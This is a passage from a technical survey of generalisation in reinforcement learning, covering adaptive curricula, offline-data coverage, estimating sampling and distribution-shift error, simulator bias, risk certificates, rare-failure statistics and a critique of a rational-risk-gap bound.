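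The comparison favours DRED in two ways. Garcin and colleagues designed the task to bring out this kind of shift, and the three methods that generate levels without the originals had no way of learning that moss matters. In a fairer test, they gave ACCEL the 512 originals to start from, and it solved 57% of held-out levels. Phasing in the edited levels gradually, while continuing to replay the originals, raised this to 89%. Replacing the edited levels with levels from the generative model raised it to 95%, but the difference from 89% was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from phasing in the generated levels gradually, which a developer could do with any generator.

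A developer who knows the true odds of chance events can correct the shift in another way. Suppose a lift is out of order in 5% of buildings and the robot can't tell until it gets there. A curriculum that replays difficult buildings may raise this to 50%, and the robot will learn to avoid lifts that usually work. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) proposes SAMPLR, in which the curriculum still picks the levels but the agent trains on simulated transitions that restore the true odds. In the paper's experiments, policies trained this way outperformed those from uncorrected methods. SAMPLR needs the intended distribution itself, rather than just the sample of levels from it that DRED needs.

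### Curricula that depend on the learner

More recent work examines which levels a curriculum should choose. An agent learns little from a level it always or never solves. The *learnability* score p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level, is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts this score and cites a 2024 finding by Rutherford and colleagues that two widely used replay scores correlate poorly with it. Learnability doesn't measure whether the chosen levels resemble those in use, so it doesn't solve the problem in Miner.

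*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) treats policy drift and curriculum drift as one feedback loop. Each policy update changes the states the agent visits. It also changes the agent's results, which an adaptive curriculum uses to choose the next training levels. The same replay rule can therefore produce different training distributions for different agents.

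Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks in three sizes. On the largest tasks, PLR kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability, while the network's weights grew and its critic became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of the weights and changing how the critic represents values improved success rates in all three sizes, with the same replay rule and number of training steps. On the largest tasks, limiting the weights accounted for nearly all of the improvement. They do not claim to have found the cause of the decline, but the result makes a failed curriculum harder to diagnose, because an unhelpful choice of levels may be a symptom of an agent that has stopped learning well.

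### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline* reinforcement learning uses only a log that someone else collected, perhaps because experiments would be dangerous, as in medicine or driving. The agent can't try actions that are missing from the log. If human drivers never took the parcels through the loading bay, no one can tell from the log whether the bay is the best route or is blocked.

The *coverage* or *concentrability coefficient* measures how badly a log matches what the agent needs to learn. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it as the smallest number C* for which

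$$\frac{d^{\star}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^{\star} \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here d*(s, a) is the share of the best policy's time spent in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the log. The coefficient C* is 1 if the best policy produced the log and infinite if the log lacks a state-action pair that the best policy visits. If the best route makes up 2% of logged deliveries, C* is 50.

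For the simplest problem, a single choice among several actions, they prove that a cautious method loses at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\star}}{N}}$$

compared with the best action, where N is the number of logged samples and the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. Mismatch and finite data multiply here instead of adding up. With C* = 50, a log of 10,000 deliveries is worth about as much as 200 deliveries on the best route. A larger log can make up for any finite mismatch, and a small mismatch does little harm if the log is large.

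The proof shows why caution matters. Suppose there are 11 routes. The best always earns a reward of 0.5 and accounts for 990 of 1,000 logged deliveries. Each of the other ten appears once and earns 1 with probability 25% and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks the route with the highest logged average has a 94% chance of picking a worse route, because that is the chance that at least one of those ten deliveries earned 1. The agent can fail this way even though the log covers the best route almost perfectly, with C* about 1.01.

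The cautious method subtracts a penalty from each average. With r̂(a) as the average reward of action a in the log, N(a) as the number of times it appears and K as the number of actions, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat{r}(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.74 for a route with one delivery and 0.06 for the best route. The lucky routes score −0.74 and the best one scores 0.44, so the agent chooses correctly.

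The penalty is the concentration bound for a fixed policy, widened by the union bound to cover all K actions. With high probability, every average therefore lies within b(a) of the true mean r(a). If â is the chosen action and a* the best one, then

$$r(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{r}(\hat{a}) - b(\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{r}(a^{\star}) - b(a^{\star}) \;\ge\; r(a^{\star}) - 2\,b(a^{\star})$$

The middle step holds because the method chose the action with the highest penalised score. The loss is at most 2b(a*), which depends on how many times the best action appears in the log, not on how well the log covers the other actions. The best action appears about N/C* times, and substituting this count into the penalty gives the √(C*/N) rate. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case once C* is 2 or more, so the multiplication comes from the problem rather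 than their algorithm.

Coverage tends to be worse when a task takes many steps. Suppose a log comes from a robot that turned left or right with equal probability at each of ten junctions, and every sequence of turns leads to a different place. Each episode had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the best route, so C* is 1,024. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, split the loss from offline learning into a part that would remain with unlimited data and a part due to limited data. They assume that the policy behind the log gives every action some chance. Unlimited data would then cover everything, which separates the two parts cleanly, but a log like the robot's can meet the assumption and still contain very little of what the agent needs.

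If the coefficient is infinite, no amount of data guarantees finding the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can then be guaranteed to outperform the policy that collected the data. This is true if the log shows only one action in each situation. Otherwise, the log may cover a better policy than the one that produced it, and Rashidinejad and colleagues' method for problems with a single choice performs nearly as well as any action the log covers well. For example, a robot that learns from drivers who never used the loading bay can still learn the best route they did use.

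*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that nobody can calculate C* exactly from a log, because it depends on the unknown best policy. Developers have to rely on substitutes such as estimated probability ratios or effective sample sizes. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proposes a less demanding coefficient that averages over the environments still plausible given the data, instead of taking the worst case. This coefficient can be finite where the worst-case version is infinite, but any guarantee based on it depends on the prior probability the developer assigned to each environment.

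## How each component is estimated

A developer who has a level generator and some access to the deployment environment can measure all three risks in the decomposition. The procedure is to freeze the trained policy and run it in three places:

1. On the training levels, the average loss is the empirical training risk.
2. On held-out levels from the same generator, the average loss estimates the risk under the training distribution.
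3. On a random sample of deployment levels, the average loss estimates the deployed risk.

The second score minus the first estimates the sampling component, and the third minus the second estimates the shift component. Suppose a new version of the delivery robot makes one delivery in each of 200 held-out buildings and 100 customers' buildings. It fails on 8% of deliveries in its training buildings, 20% in the held-out buildings and 35% in the customers' buildings. The sampling component is then 12 percentage points and the shift component is 15.

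A failure rate p measured on n independent levels has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 5.5 points for the held-out buildings and 9.3 for the customers' buildings. The shift component depends on both scores, so its margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times 0.80}{200}+\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{100}}\approx 0.109$$

or about 11 points. The true shift component could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 26 points. The sampling component has a margin of only 5.5 points, because the empirical training risk is by definition the measured figure.

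These tests show that both components are probably real, but not which is larger. The two estimates differ by 3 points, with a margin of about 14.5 on that difference. The margin is so wide because the held-out score is used to calculate both components. If the 200 held-out buildings happen to be hard, the sampling component comes out too high and the shift component too low by the same amount.

A generator can produce held-out levels with very little effort. With 10,000 of them, the margin on the difference between the components falls to about 9.5 points, nearly all of it from the sampling of customers' buildings. Reducing the margin on the shift component to 5 points would take about 360 customers' buildings. The customers also have to be a random sample, because testing only in volunteers' buildings measures the shift to those buildings rather than to customers' buildings in general.

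### Levels, episodes and training runs

Running ten deliveries in each of the 200 held-out buildings gives 2,000 results but still only 200 buildings. With m levels and n episodes on each, the variance of the average loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{mn}$$

where the first variance describes how much the exact risk differs from level to level, and the second describes how much the outcome varies between episodes on the same level. More episodes reduce only the second term.

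Suppose the robot never fails in half of the held-out buildings and fails 40% of the time in the other half. The average failure rate is still 20%, and the margins are as follows.

| Held-out buildings | Deliveries in each | Total deliveries | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 5.5 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.2 points |
| 200 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.8 points |

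If the robot instead always failed in a fifth of the buildings and never failed in the rest, more deliveries in the same 200 buildings would not reduce the margin. Games with deterministic transitions, such as those in Procgen, are closer to this case.

A developer who treats the 2,000 deliveries in 200 buildings as independent will report a margin of 1.8 points when the correct figure is 3.2. The developer can correct this by averaging the results within each building and calculating the margin from the spread of those 200 averages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that physical trials may also be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. It also notes that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials each may differ only by chance; the margin on that difference is about 29 points.

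Training runs are a third source of variation. The three scores describe one frozen policy, and retraining with a different random seed would produce another policy with different scores. This doesn't matter to a developer who plans to ship the frozen policy, but a claim about a training method needs several runs. Garcin and colleagues used five per game in their Procgen comparison. If all the runs face the same 100 customers' buildings, adding runs will not average out the sampling error from the choice of buildings.

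When every available level is needed for training, none may be left to hold out. Garcin and colleagues point out that their measure of how easily a classifier can recognise the training levels needs no held-out levels. It can help rank training methods, but it does not give the sampling component in points.

### Choosing a policy on the held-out levels

Held-out levels give an unbiased estimate only if they were not used to train or select the policy. Suppose the robot's makers train 20 versions, test each in the same 200 held-out buildings and keep the best. If every version has a true failure rate of 20% and their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will average about 15%. The makers would then estimate the sampling component at 7 points instead of 12 and the shift component at 20 instead of 15. The total gap stays at 27 points, but they might pay for more varied buildings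 when more buildings of the same kind would have helped almost as much.

Choosing among many policies on the same test levels biases the estimate, just as choosing among them on the same training episodes does. The bias is smaller if the policies tend to fail on the same levels. The safe procedure is to choose a policy on one set of held-out levels and measure it on a fresh set.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this bias in image classification, where researchers had tuned models on the same public test sets for almost a decade. They built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. They then split the rise in error from the old test set to the new one into three parts. With P as the distribution behind the old test set and P′ as the one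 behind the new, and with the signs arranged so that positive means worse,

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}}-\hat{R}_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{\left[R_P-\hat{R}_{\text{old}}\right]}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{\left[R_{P'}-R_P\right]}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{\left[\hat{R}_{\text{new}}-R_{P'}\right]}_{\text{generalisation gap}}$$

The adaptivity gap is the bias from reusing the old test set, and the distribution gap is a component due to distribution shift. The term "generalisation gap" has a much narrower meaning here than usual, since it covers only the sampling error in the new test set.

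Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. Chance in the new test set can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 points either way. Recht and colleagues could not separate the other two gaps, adaptivity and distribution shift, for a single model, because that requires R_P, the error on fresh images from exactly the original distribution, and nobody has such images.

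Recht and colleagues instead compared many models and found that later ones lost less accuracy than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of model fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning on the old test set were the main cause, later models should have lost more, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drop comes mainly from a distribution gap. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

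The comparison is good evidence that the progress on the old test sets was real, but it doesn't show that the adaptivity gap was zero. Later models may have been more tuned to the old images and also better at classifying new ones. The trend also depends on how the change is measured, since the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older model's error rate less than doubled.

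Developers who train agents on generated levels can run the generator with new seeds and measure R_P directly, which separates adaptivity from shift for a single policy. Developers who rely on scans of real homes have the same problem as Recht and colleagues, because a second round of scans may include different kinds of homes.

### Comparing the simulator with reality

If testing in a hundred customers' buildings is too expensive or too dangerous, the developer can instead check the simulator one step at a time. The developer records real transitions, puts the simulator into each recorded state, applies the same action and compares the simulated result with the real one.

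A result called the Simulation Lemma, which *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* restates, converts these one-step errors into a bound on the error in the policy's value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(V_{\text{sim}}-V_{\text{real}}\right)^2\right]\le 2H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_r+\ell_T\right]$$

The reward error ℓ_r is the squared error in the expected reward for one step. The transition error ℓ_T is the squared difference between the expected value of the next state under the simulator's transition rule and under the real one. Simulator errors that don't change this expected value therefore add nothing to ℓ_T, even if the simulated and real states look quite different.

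For long episodes, the bound guarantees a small total error only if the error at each step is very small. Suppose the value is the robot's chance of completing the delivery, the rewards are exact, and each simulated step gets that chance wrong by 0.1 percentage points. Over 512 steps, the bound on the total error is 72 points. Reducing it to 7 points would require errors of 0.01 points per step, which take a lot of data to measure because real outcomes vary randomly.

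The average on the right-hand side is over the states the policy visits in the real environment. A developer with complete real episodes from the policy could count the failures directly, so in practice the transitions usually come from human drivers or an earlier policy. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* derives a bound for this case. The bound gives more weight to logged sequences in which every action so far matches the new policy, and adds a penalty for the difference between states where the next logged action matches and states where it doesn't. Without such a correction, a simulator can pass the test in every corridor the drivers used but still be wrong about the loading bay.

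### Evaluating a policy from deployment logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform. If human drivers have already delivered parcels in customers' buildings, their log may be enough to estimate the robot's deployed risk before its first delivery. Subtracting the held-out score from this estimate gives the shift component.

One family of methods uses the importance weights described earlier. These methods are especially unreliable for a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, because an episode then contributes to the estimate only if every logged action matches the policy's. If the drivers choose the same action as the robot's policy with 99% probability at each step, only about one in 170 episodes of 512 steps will match throughout.

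Another approach is to fit a model of the transitions and rewards to the log and run the new policy in the model. The model's estimates vary less but can be wrong even with unlimited data, since the fit is best in the states the drivers visited most. *Doubly robust* methods start from the model's prediction and use the importance weights only to correct its errors. According to *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, doubly robust estimates have sometimes been orders of magnitude more precise.

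All three approaches normally assume coverage, meaning that the drivers had some chance of taking every action the new policy would take. They also normally assume that nothing missing from the log influenced the drivers' choices. Suppose drivers enter the loading bay only when they can't hear a lorry. If the log doesn't record sound, the bay looks safe, and a robot that enters at any time will do worse than the estimate.

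The methods correct for a change of policy but assume the environment stays the same, so a log from current customers gives an estimate only for those customers. If next year's customers have wetter floors, or the log comes from the training simulator, the estimate leaves out the shift the developer wants to know about.

An estimate from the log can also be accurate on average but wrong for individual buildings, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* therefore aims for accuracy at each starting state. If the mix of customers later changes, a developer can reweight good estimates for individual buildings to get a new average, which isn't possible with only the old average.

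No correction is necessary when decisions don't affect what happens next. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for judging whether software agents are fit for use in companies, allows developers to replay a frozen policy over saved runs if its choices leave those runs unchanged. Otherwise, they have to run or simulate the policy. For example, they could replay a rule that flags finished deliveries for inspection, but they would have to run or simulate one that steers the robot.

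### The bias from optimising in a simulator

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a policy's loss from simulation alone. They train robot controllers with domain randomisation, so a level here is one random setting of the simulator's masses, friction and delays. Let J(θ) be the expected return of the policy with parameters θ over all settings, with its maximum at θ*, and let Ĵ_n(θ) be the average over n sampled settings, with its maximum at θ_n*. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

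$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}_n(\theta_n^{\star})\right]-J(\theta^{\star})\;\ge\;0$$

It is never negative, because the best score on a finite sample includes some luck. Muratore and colleagues also prove that it does not increase as n grows.

Their algorithm, SPOTA, estimates how much better a policy could be:

1. Train a candidate policy on a random set of simulator settings.
2. Draw several new sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
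3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's own settings, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record the difference in return.
4. If a reference policy does worse than the candidate, substitute a better one, or record zero if there is none.
5. Resample the recorded differences many times to get an upper confidence bound on their average.
6. If the bound is above a chosen threshold, start again with more settings.

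Without the adjustment in step 4, and if training always finds the best policy for its settings, the expected difference for a candidate θ_c splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}_n(\theta_n^{\star})\right]-J(\theta_c)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{J}_n(\theta_n^{\star})\right]-J(\theta^{\star})}_{\text{simulation optimisation bias}}+\underbrace{J(\theta^{\star})-J(\theta_c)}_{\text{optimality gap}}$$

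The left-hand side is closely related to the sampling component. The reference policy's score is a training score, and the candidate's score on the same settings is a held-out score. If both policies trained on the same number of settings, the expected difference is the sampling component in units of return. SPOTA's extra training allows the two scores to be compared on identical settings, which removes variation caused by differences in the settings' difficulty. Replacing negative differences raises the estimate.

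Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. The final bounds were 46.42 and 55.14 in units of return, so they are not comparable between the tasks. They ran each policy on the real devices, 40 times for the ball and 10 times for the pole. The policies trained with randomisation worked in most cases. Policies trained on a single simulator setting solved the task in simulation but failed in all but two of the real ball runs and in every real pole run.

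The bound doesn't apply to the move from simulation to reality. Muratore and colleagues state that it assumes the simulated distribution covers the target, which nobody can guarantee for a physical system. They found a larger difference between simulation and reality for the cart, which they blame on effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) describes the same assumption, that the real parameters have a non-zero probability under the simulated distribution, as the hypothesis behind domain randomisation in general.

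A policy can lose very little on average over all simulated floors and still lose a lot on a customer's floor, even if that floor is well within the simulated range. The bound applies to settings drawn at random from the simulated distribution, so it assumes a shift component of zero. A follow-up by Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020), *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, adjusts the simulated distribution using returns from the real system, so it loses the advantage of needing no real data.

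### Risk certificates for trained controllers

A *risk certificate* is a bound on a model's expected error that a developer can calculate from data. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) calculate risk certificates for simulated walking and running robots in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. They train an agent for up to 300,000 steps, freeze its policy and record 100 episodes. They then train a second neural network to predict the discounted return from the states in those episodes, and bound its squared prediction error using PAC-Bayes. They test the bound on another 100 episodes.

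To get a prior close to the final model, Tasdighi and colleagues divide the 100 episodes into six portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50. They train a network on each portion and use it as the prior for the next. The bound at each stage is the sum of a bound on the improvement over the previous stage and half of the previous bound.

The table shows results for the fully trained agents, averaged over five training runs. The errors are squared and divided by the highest return in each environment, so they are not percentages of the return. The simple bound uses a prior chosen without data. The two-part bound uses a prior trained on half of the episodes and is calculated on the rest.

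| Simulated robot | Test error of the six-part network | Six-part bound | Two-part bound | Simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.041 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.115 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.049 | 0.115 |
| Hopper | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.188 |
| Humanoid | 0.089 | 0.244 | 0.206 | 0.247 |
| Walker2d | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.111 |

The six-part bounds are about 1.6 to 2.8 times the test error, which is close for a method of this kind. The two-part bound is lower than the six-part bound on three of the five robots and about equal on the other two, so these averages don't support Tasdighi and colleagues' claim that splitting the data into more parts generally gives the tightest results. The six-part method looks better on most of the robots only if one counts the bound from its last stage and leaves out the contribution from earlier stages.

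Bounds for less trained agents could be very loose. For the least trained Hopper agents, the six-part bound ranged from 0.215 to 2.850 across five runs, and one agent with a test error of 0.004 had a bound of 1.629.

A buyer would want to know the chance of a low return, but the certificate bounds the error in predicting the return. A robot that falls over at the first step every time could get an excellent certificate because its return is easy to predict. The concentration bound for independent episodes is enough to bound the failure rate of a frozen policy.

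The formal guarantee also has a weakness, because its bound assumes independent data. Tasdighi and colleagues try to achieve this by keeping only every third or fifth step, but returns that start three steps apart share nearly all their rewards, so the remaining data are still far from independent. The guarantee also assumes no distribution shift, since the recorded and test episodes come from the same simulator. Tasdighi and colleagues name a test on a physical robot as the next major step.

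### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A robot that completes every test delivery has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. *Physical AI* gives the exact limits as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 deliveries would take about 30,000 deliveries without a failure.

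The choice of unit also matters here. Suppose the robot completes 1,000 deliveries in ten buildings without a failure. If failures depend on chance events during a delivery, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3% of deliveries. If they depend on the building, there have been only ten trials, so the robot might still fail in up to 26% of buildings. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, adds that software updates and changing surroundings can invalidate the assumption of a constant failure rate.

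*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes two usual ways to estimate rare risks without enormous tests. One is to test more often in situations likely to cause failures, then correct for how rare those situations are. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), engineers stage a hazardous traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track because it seldom occurs on the road. Suppose the delivery robot meets a glass door once in 500 deliveries and passes 1,000 staged tests without a failure. Its failure rate at glass doors is then at most 0.3%, so they cause at most about one failure in 167,000 deliveries. It would take about 500,000 ordinary deliveries to establish this. But the result covers only glass doors, and it depends on knowing how often customers have them.

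The other way is to extrapolate from the worst cases in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this for language models, which may answer billions of queries after being tested on a thousand. They measure each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, rather than recording whether a single answer was harmful. A test with no harmful answers can therefore still show that some queries were more likely than others to produce one.

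Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that such scores often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a harmful-answer probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the most dangerous query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400.

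They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Some forecasts were far off, which raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues note that a forecast based on ten queries is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

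*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a similar approach. However, its extrapolation was much shorter, using 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst cases in the other 70%, a group little more than twice as large. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead fine-tunes the model to make forecasts from a small test more accurate.

All three studies draw their test and deployment sets from the same pool, so their forecasts cover the effect of scale but not of distribution shift. If users invent a new way of phrasing harmful requests after release, the ten most dangerous queries in the old test may be a poor guide to the most dangerous new ones.

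## The rational risk gap: definitions, bounds and experiments

A developer who can't test a policy in deployment might hope to bound the generalisation gap by theory instead. Qian and colleagues prove a bound with separate terms for a changed environment, policy drift and a limited number of episodes. They take the word "rational" from economics, where it describes an agent that maximises its utility.

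### Scoring one action at a time

Let Q\*†(s, a) be the return that an agent can expect in deployment if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The dagger marks the deployment environment. An action is *perfectly rational* if no other action in that state has a higher Q\*†, and a° stands for such an action. The *rational value loss* of any action a is

$$\Delta^{\dagger}(s,a)=Q^{*,\dagger}(s,a^{\circ})-Q^{*,\dagger}(s,a)$$

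The *expected rational value risk* adds up the average loss at every step, over the states that the policy itself visits in deployment:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D_h^{\dagger}}\left[\Delta_h^{\dagger}(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

Here D is the distribution of states at step h, and π(s) is the action the policy takes in state s.

Suppose the best possible return on a delivery is 10. At the first junction the robot takes a turn that lowers the most it can get to 7, a loss of 3. Later it brakes too late at a door, which lowers the most it can get to 5, a loss of 2. It makes no other mistakes and finishes with a return of 5. The two losses add up to 5, the difference between the best possible return and the one it got.

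When the rational value risk is summed over steps, the intermediate values cancel in expectation, because the value left after one step is the starting point for the next. The expected rational value risk is therefore the best attainable expected return minus the policy's own, which is the ordinary deployed risk with the shortfall in return as the loss. Qian and colleagues describe their perspective as "local and immediate" and say that a rational agent in their sense need not anticipate the future. But Q\*† includes all later rewards, so an agent that ignored the future would often choose the wrong action by this definition.

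### The training counterpart

The *empirical rational value risk* is an average over T training episodes:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Delta_h\left(s_h^t,\pi(s_h^t)\right)$$

Δ without the dagger is the loss measured by Q\*, the optimal value in the training environment. The states come from the training log, so earlier versions of the policy visited them, but the actions are those the final policy would take in those states. The *rational risk gap* is the absolute difference between the expected and the empirical risk.

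When the final policy's actions are evaluated in states that earlier policies visited, the losses no longer add up to a shortfall in return. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each of 100 steps that it stays on a raised walkway and nothing after driving off. Every earlier version stayed on, but the final version drives off at the first step. Its deployed risk is 100, since it earns nothing instead of 100. But the log contains 100 walkway states per episode, and in each of them the final policy would lose all the remaining reward. The empirical risk is therefore 100 + 99 + ... + 1 = 5,050. The gap is 4,950, even though deployment is identical to training, and a longer log would not reduce it.

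This is an extreme case, but it shows that the empirical risk can count one mistake many times over.

### Splitting the gap

Lemma 2 of the paper applies the usual step of subtracting a middle term and adding it back. At each step of the episode, the risk is the difference between two expected values, one for the best action and one for the policy's action. For either of them,

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_h^{\dagger}}Q_h^{*,\dagger}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}Q_h^{*}(s_h^t)=\underbrace{\left[\mathbb{E}_{D_h^{\dagger}}Q_h^{*,\dagger}-\mathbb{E}_{D_h}Q_h^{*}\right]}_{\text{extrinsic}}+\underbrace{\left[\mathbb{E}_{D_h}Q_h^{*}-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}Q_h^{*}(s_h^t)\right]}_{\text{intrinsic}}$$

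where the formula leaves out the action for brevity. The middle term is the expected value in the training environment, over the states that the final policy would visit there. Taking absolute values and adding over all steps gives an *extrinsic rational gap* and an *intrinsic rational gap*. Each appears twice in the final bound, once for the best action and once for the policy's.

The extrinsic gap is larger than it needs to be because the split applies to values rather than losses. Suppose every customer's lift is slow, which reduces a robot's return by 2 points whatever it does. The best attainable return also falls by 2, so the robot's shortfall is unchanged. But the extrinsic gap counts the 2 points twice, once for the best action and once for the policy's action.

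### The extrinsic bound

Theorem 1 bounds the extrinsic gap using Wasserstein distances. Let p₀ and p be the initial-state distribution and transition rule in training, and p₀† and p† those in deployment. W(p†, p) is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the next-state distributions under p† and p.

Two things separate deployment values from training values. The first is that the policy visits different states. Qian and colleagues assume (Assumption 3) that the distance between the two state distributions grows by at most a fixed amount per step:

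$$W(D_{h+1}^{\dagger},D_{h+1})\le W(D_h^{\dagger},D_h)+L_p\,W(p^{\dagger},p)$$

By step h, the distance is then at most W(p₀†, p₀) + (h − 1)L_p W(p†, p). They also assume the values are smooth, so the change in value is at most this distance times a constant L_s.

The same state can also have a different value in deployment, because the rest of the episode follows the changed transition rule. Working backwards from the last step, where no future remains, each step adds at most L_s W(p†, p) to the difference. At step h this comes to (H − h)L_s W(p†, p). Adding both effects over the whole episode gives Theorem 1:

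$$\text{extrinsic gap}\le L_sH\,W(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+H^2L_s(L_p+1)\,W(p^{\dagger},p)$$

The exact sum has H(H − 1)/2 where the theorem has H². For H = 100 steps, that is 4,950 instead of 10,000, so the second term could be about half as large with the same proof.

Assumption 3 is strong because it lets differences add up but not multiply, whereas Wang and colleagues allow a difference to grow by a factor ν at every step. Suppose deployment changes only the starting point, moving it half a metre to the other side of an open doorway. The transition rule is the same, so W(p†, p) is zero, and under Assumption 3 the two state distributions can never be more than half a metre apart. A policy that goes left from one starting point and right from the other violates this limit within a second.

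The assumption turns out to be unnecessary for bounding the shift component itself. The policy's shortfall is the best attainable return minus its own return, both measured from the starting state. If the policy's own value function is as smooth as the optimal one, the backward argument applies to both returns and gives

$$\left|\text{shift component}\right|\le 2L_s\,W(p_0^{\dagger},p_0)+2(H-1)L_s\,W(p^{\dagger},p)$$

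With H = 100 and L_p = 1, the multiplier on the transition distance is 198L_s, compared with 40,000L_s in the paper's full bound. The smaller multiplier still accounts for compounding, because L_s is large in an environment that magnifies small differences, but it includes the horizon only once.

### The intrinsic bound

Theorem 2 splits the intrinsic gap into policy drift and sampling error. The logged states came from policies π₁ to π_T, so the proof first compares the final policy's state distribution with the average of those policies' state distributions, then compares that average with the states the agent visited.

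For the first comparison, Qian and colleagues obtain a bound of L_Π√(2 log|A|) at each step, where |A| is the number of actions and the constant L_Π limits how much the expected value can change when the policy changes. They measure the difference between policies by *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between action probabilities. Total variation is at most 1, so L_Π alone is a valid bound even if every earlier policy was as different as possible from the final one. It is also a better bound, because √(2 log|A|) is about 1.18 with two actions and 1.89 with six.

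The drift term does not contain T, but actual drift can shrink as training continues. If training settles on a policy after 3,000 episodes and continues to 300,000, 99% of the log comes from that policy, so the average drift is small.

The second comparison is the familiar one between a sample and its distribution. It produces the empirical Rademacher complexity of a class of functions and a concentration term. Applying the argument at all H steps at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, gives

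$$\text{intrinsic gap}\le L_{\Pi}H\sqrt{2\log|A|}+2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_h+3H^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4H/\delta)}{2T}}$$

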